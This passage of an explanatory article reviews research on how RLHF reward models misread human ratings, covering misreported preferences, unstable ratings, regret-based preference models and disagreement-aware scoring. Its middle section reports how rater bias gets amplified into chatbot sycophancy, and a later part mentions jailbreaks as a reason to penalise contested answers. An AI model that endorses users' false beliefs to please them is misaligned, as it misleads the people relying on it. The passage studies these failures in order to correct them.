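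The majority could also get its way by lying. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer C to B, A would have the highest Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Some developers replace the ratings of each pair with the majority's verdict before training. A would then win, because the majority prefers it to both B and C, but the reward model's training data would no longer show that people disagreed.

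### Do ratings record preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack the preferences that voting rules assume voters have. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers.

Raters must choose an answer even when they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the result a non-attitude. Some raters construct a preference on the spot that depends on the wording or on what they happen to notice, and others may misread the task. Genuine preferences should stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

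The researchers looked for instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent of 673. The PluriHarms figure may be too high, because more than half of those observations came from pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful.

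Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing in different words, which makes them a cleaner test. The two ratings in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on content, assuming that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from how they classified the cases.

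In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower than the other half's, whereas random errors would mostly have cancelled out. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers describe the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but if the two halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

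Filtering shows that the labels depend on which raters a company keeps, but it can't prove that the new labels are better. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, like the participant who always filled the left-hand account. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so strict raters may look more consistent for that reason alone. Some close verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random.

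Consistency checks also miss raters who each reliably apply a different standard, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering improves the reward models that developers train on the ratings. Finding out would require an independent standard of what counts as harmful.

### Ratings that reward agreement

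A bias that most raters share is harder to detect, because it makes them agree with each other. Such a bias can lead to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse users' beliefs even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a slight bias in ratings can become a much larger one in a chatbot's behaviour.

When a prompt contains a false claim, raters can compare pairs of answers in which one agrees with the claim and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, and the log odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive when averaged over all the pairs, then agreeing answers get higher scores on average. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time in every pair, the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.49 higher than the correcting one.

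The chatbot's training then amplifies this gap. Suppose the original chatbot agrees with the false claim 30 per cent of the time and τ is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.49/0.2), or about 11.6, so the trained chatbot agrees 83 per cent of the time. If the original chatbot never agreed, the trained one would never agree either.

Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without making the chatbot more sycophantic. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the user's claim is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer is then −0.11, so mild training would make the chatbot less sycophantic. The effect of strong training is harder to predict, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the average.

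Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the results more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the rest.

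This supports the account of the second step, from scores to behaviour. It doesn't show that biased raters produced the scores, since a reward model could also make such mistakes by generalising badly. For the first step, Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2024 that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

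They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is 0.49 in the example above. They prove that this changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they have not tested it. Ratings alone are not enough to apply the penalty, because developers would also need to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably.

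Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another shared bias. Raters who spend long periods reading distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of ratings come from raters affected this way, and they are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the comforting answer scores about 0.12 higher. Adding raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

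This is an argument with illustrative numbers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis to test. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators. Nobody has shown that strain changes how people compare chatbot answers.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

Bradley–Terry also needs an assumption about what raters are comparing. In games and robotics, raters often watch two short clips of behaviour, and the standard model assumes they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a counterexample in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape has reduced the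 reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When chance plays no part,

regret = value of the starting state − (total reward in the clip + value of the final state)

where each value assumes perfect behaviour from then on. The probability of preferring one clip follows the same formula as before, with minus its regret in place of its total reward.

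*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two clips that both have a total reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4. This would happen if every step carried a penalty of 1 and one clip showed two steps towards the goal while the other showed two steps away from it, which would add four steps to the route. The standard model predicts that raters will be evenly split between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98 per cent will prefer the one that moves towards the goal.

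Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips in a gridworld. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the model based on total reward, and the rewards learned with it produced better behaviour. They also proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while preferences based on total reward are sometimes not enough. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions and care more about decisions than luck, so that they wouldn't admire someone for buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

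The two models agree when both clips start in the same place, involve no chance and run until the task is over. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly fit this description, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that either model can justify the main method of fine-tuning language models. The models could still differ in longer conversations. For example, a chatbot that asks a clarifying question hasn't helped much yet, but it may have made a good answer more likely.

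### Modelling raters or asking them more

Some remedies keep the Bradley–Terry model but give each rater their own rationality coefficient. The log-odds that rater j prefers answer A to answer B are then βⱼ × (r(A) − r(B)). If the size of the gap between two answers is known but not which is better, one choice by a rater with a β of 2 counts as much as four by raters with a β of 0.5. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from tasks with known objectives. Chatbot rating tasks usually have no known objective, so developers have to estimate β from how well each rater's choices fit the shared scores.

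This works if raters want the same things and differ only in how careful they are. In the 60/40 example, it would make the problem worse, because the people who strongly prefer B keep contradicting the shared scores, so they look unreliable and lose influence. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which β also varies with the type of question or the rater's background, and others that fit separate scores for different people. Developers who use separate scores still have to decide whose scores a shared chatbot should follow.

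Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. If an answer wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad rivals, for example, it probably divides raters and should get a wide range. They tested the method on a data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others had chosen the one that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each rating used.

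This is useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, often by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. An answer that does well on one standard and badly on the other gets a wide range of scores. Penalising wide ranges made the reward model prefer jailbroken answers much less often. But the penalty is a choice about how to handle disagreement, and it would also count against a controversial answer that deserved to be preferred.

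Developers can also collect more information from raters. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. One comparison per rater gives an even split, but raters with no preference would produce the same split. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per rater can reveal how many people hold each set of preferences, under some assumptions about how those preferences vary. It can also help to ask raters to choose the best of three answers, or to record how long they take to choose, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did for other kinds of choices.

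*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes the opposite approach by trying to get people to choose the way the developers' model assumes. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or a different interface could lead raters to judge either decisions or outcomes. This would reduce misspecification, but the ratings would be useful only if the standard raters learned to apply was the one they cared about.

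### When ranking is enough

Many of these remedies require extra data, and the standard model may be good enough if developers only need to know which answers are better. Suppose raters share the same underlying scores and choose the better of two answers more often when the gap between them is wider. Whatever the exact shape of the raters' errors, a better answer will then do better against every rival, so it will have a higher Borda count. Bradley–Terry will also rank it higher, although the estimated gaps between scores will be wrong.

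When a chatbot writes several answers and software keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters. The usual training also depends on the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly the chatbot favours each answer.

The argument also assumes that the reward model can give every answer its own score. In practice, one model has to score answers to all kinds of questions, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

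Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard model is reasonable when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the task. They think many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers meet these conditions. The question about South Africa's president probably does. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much the inconsistencies they found affect finished chatbots. Shapira and colleagues' results are partly reassuring, since reward models scored the correction higher on most questions. But when raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user's mistake, a ranking that accurately reflects their choices puts that false answer first.
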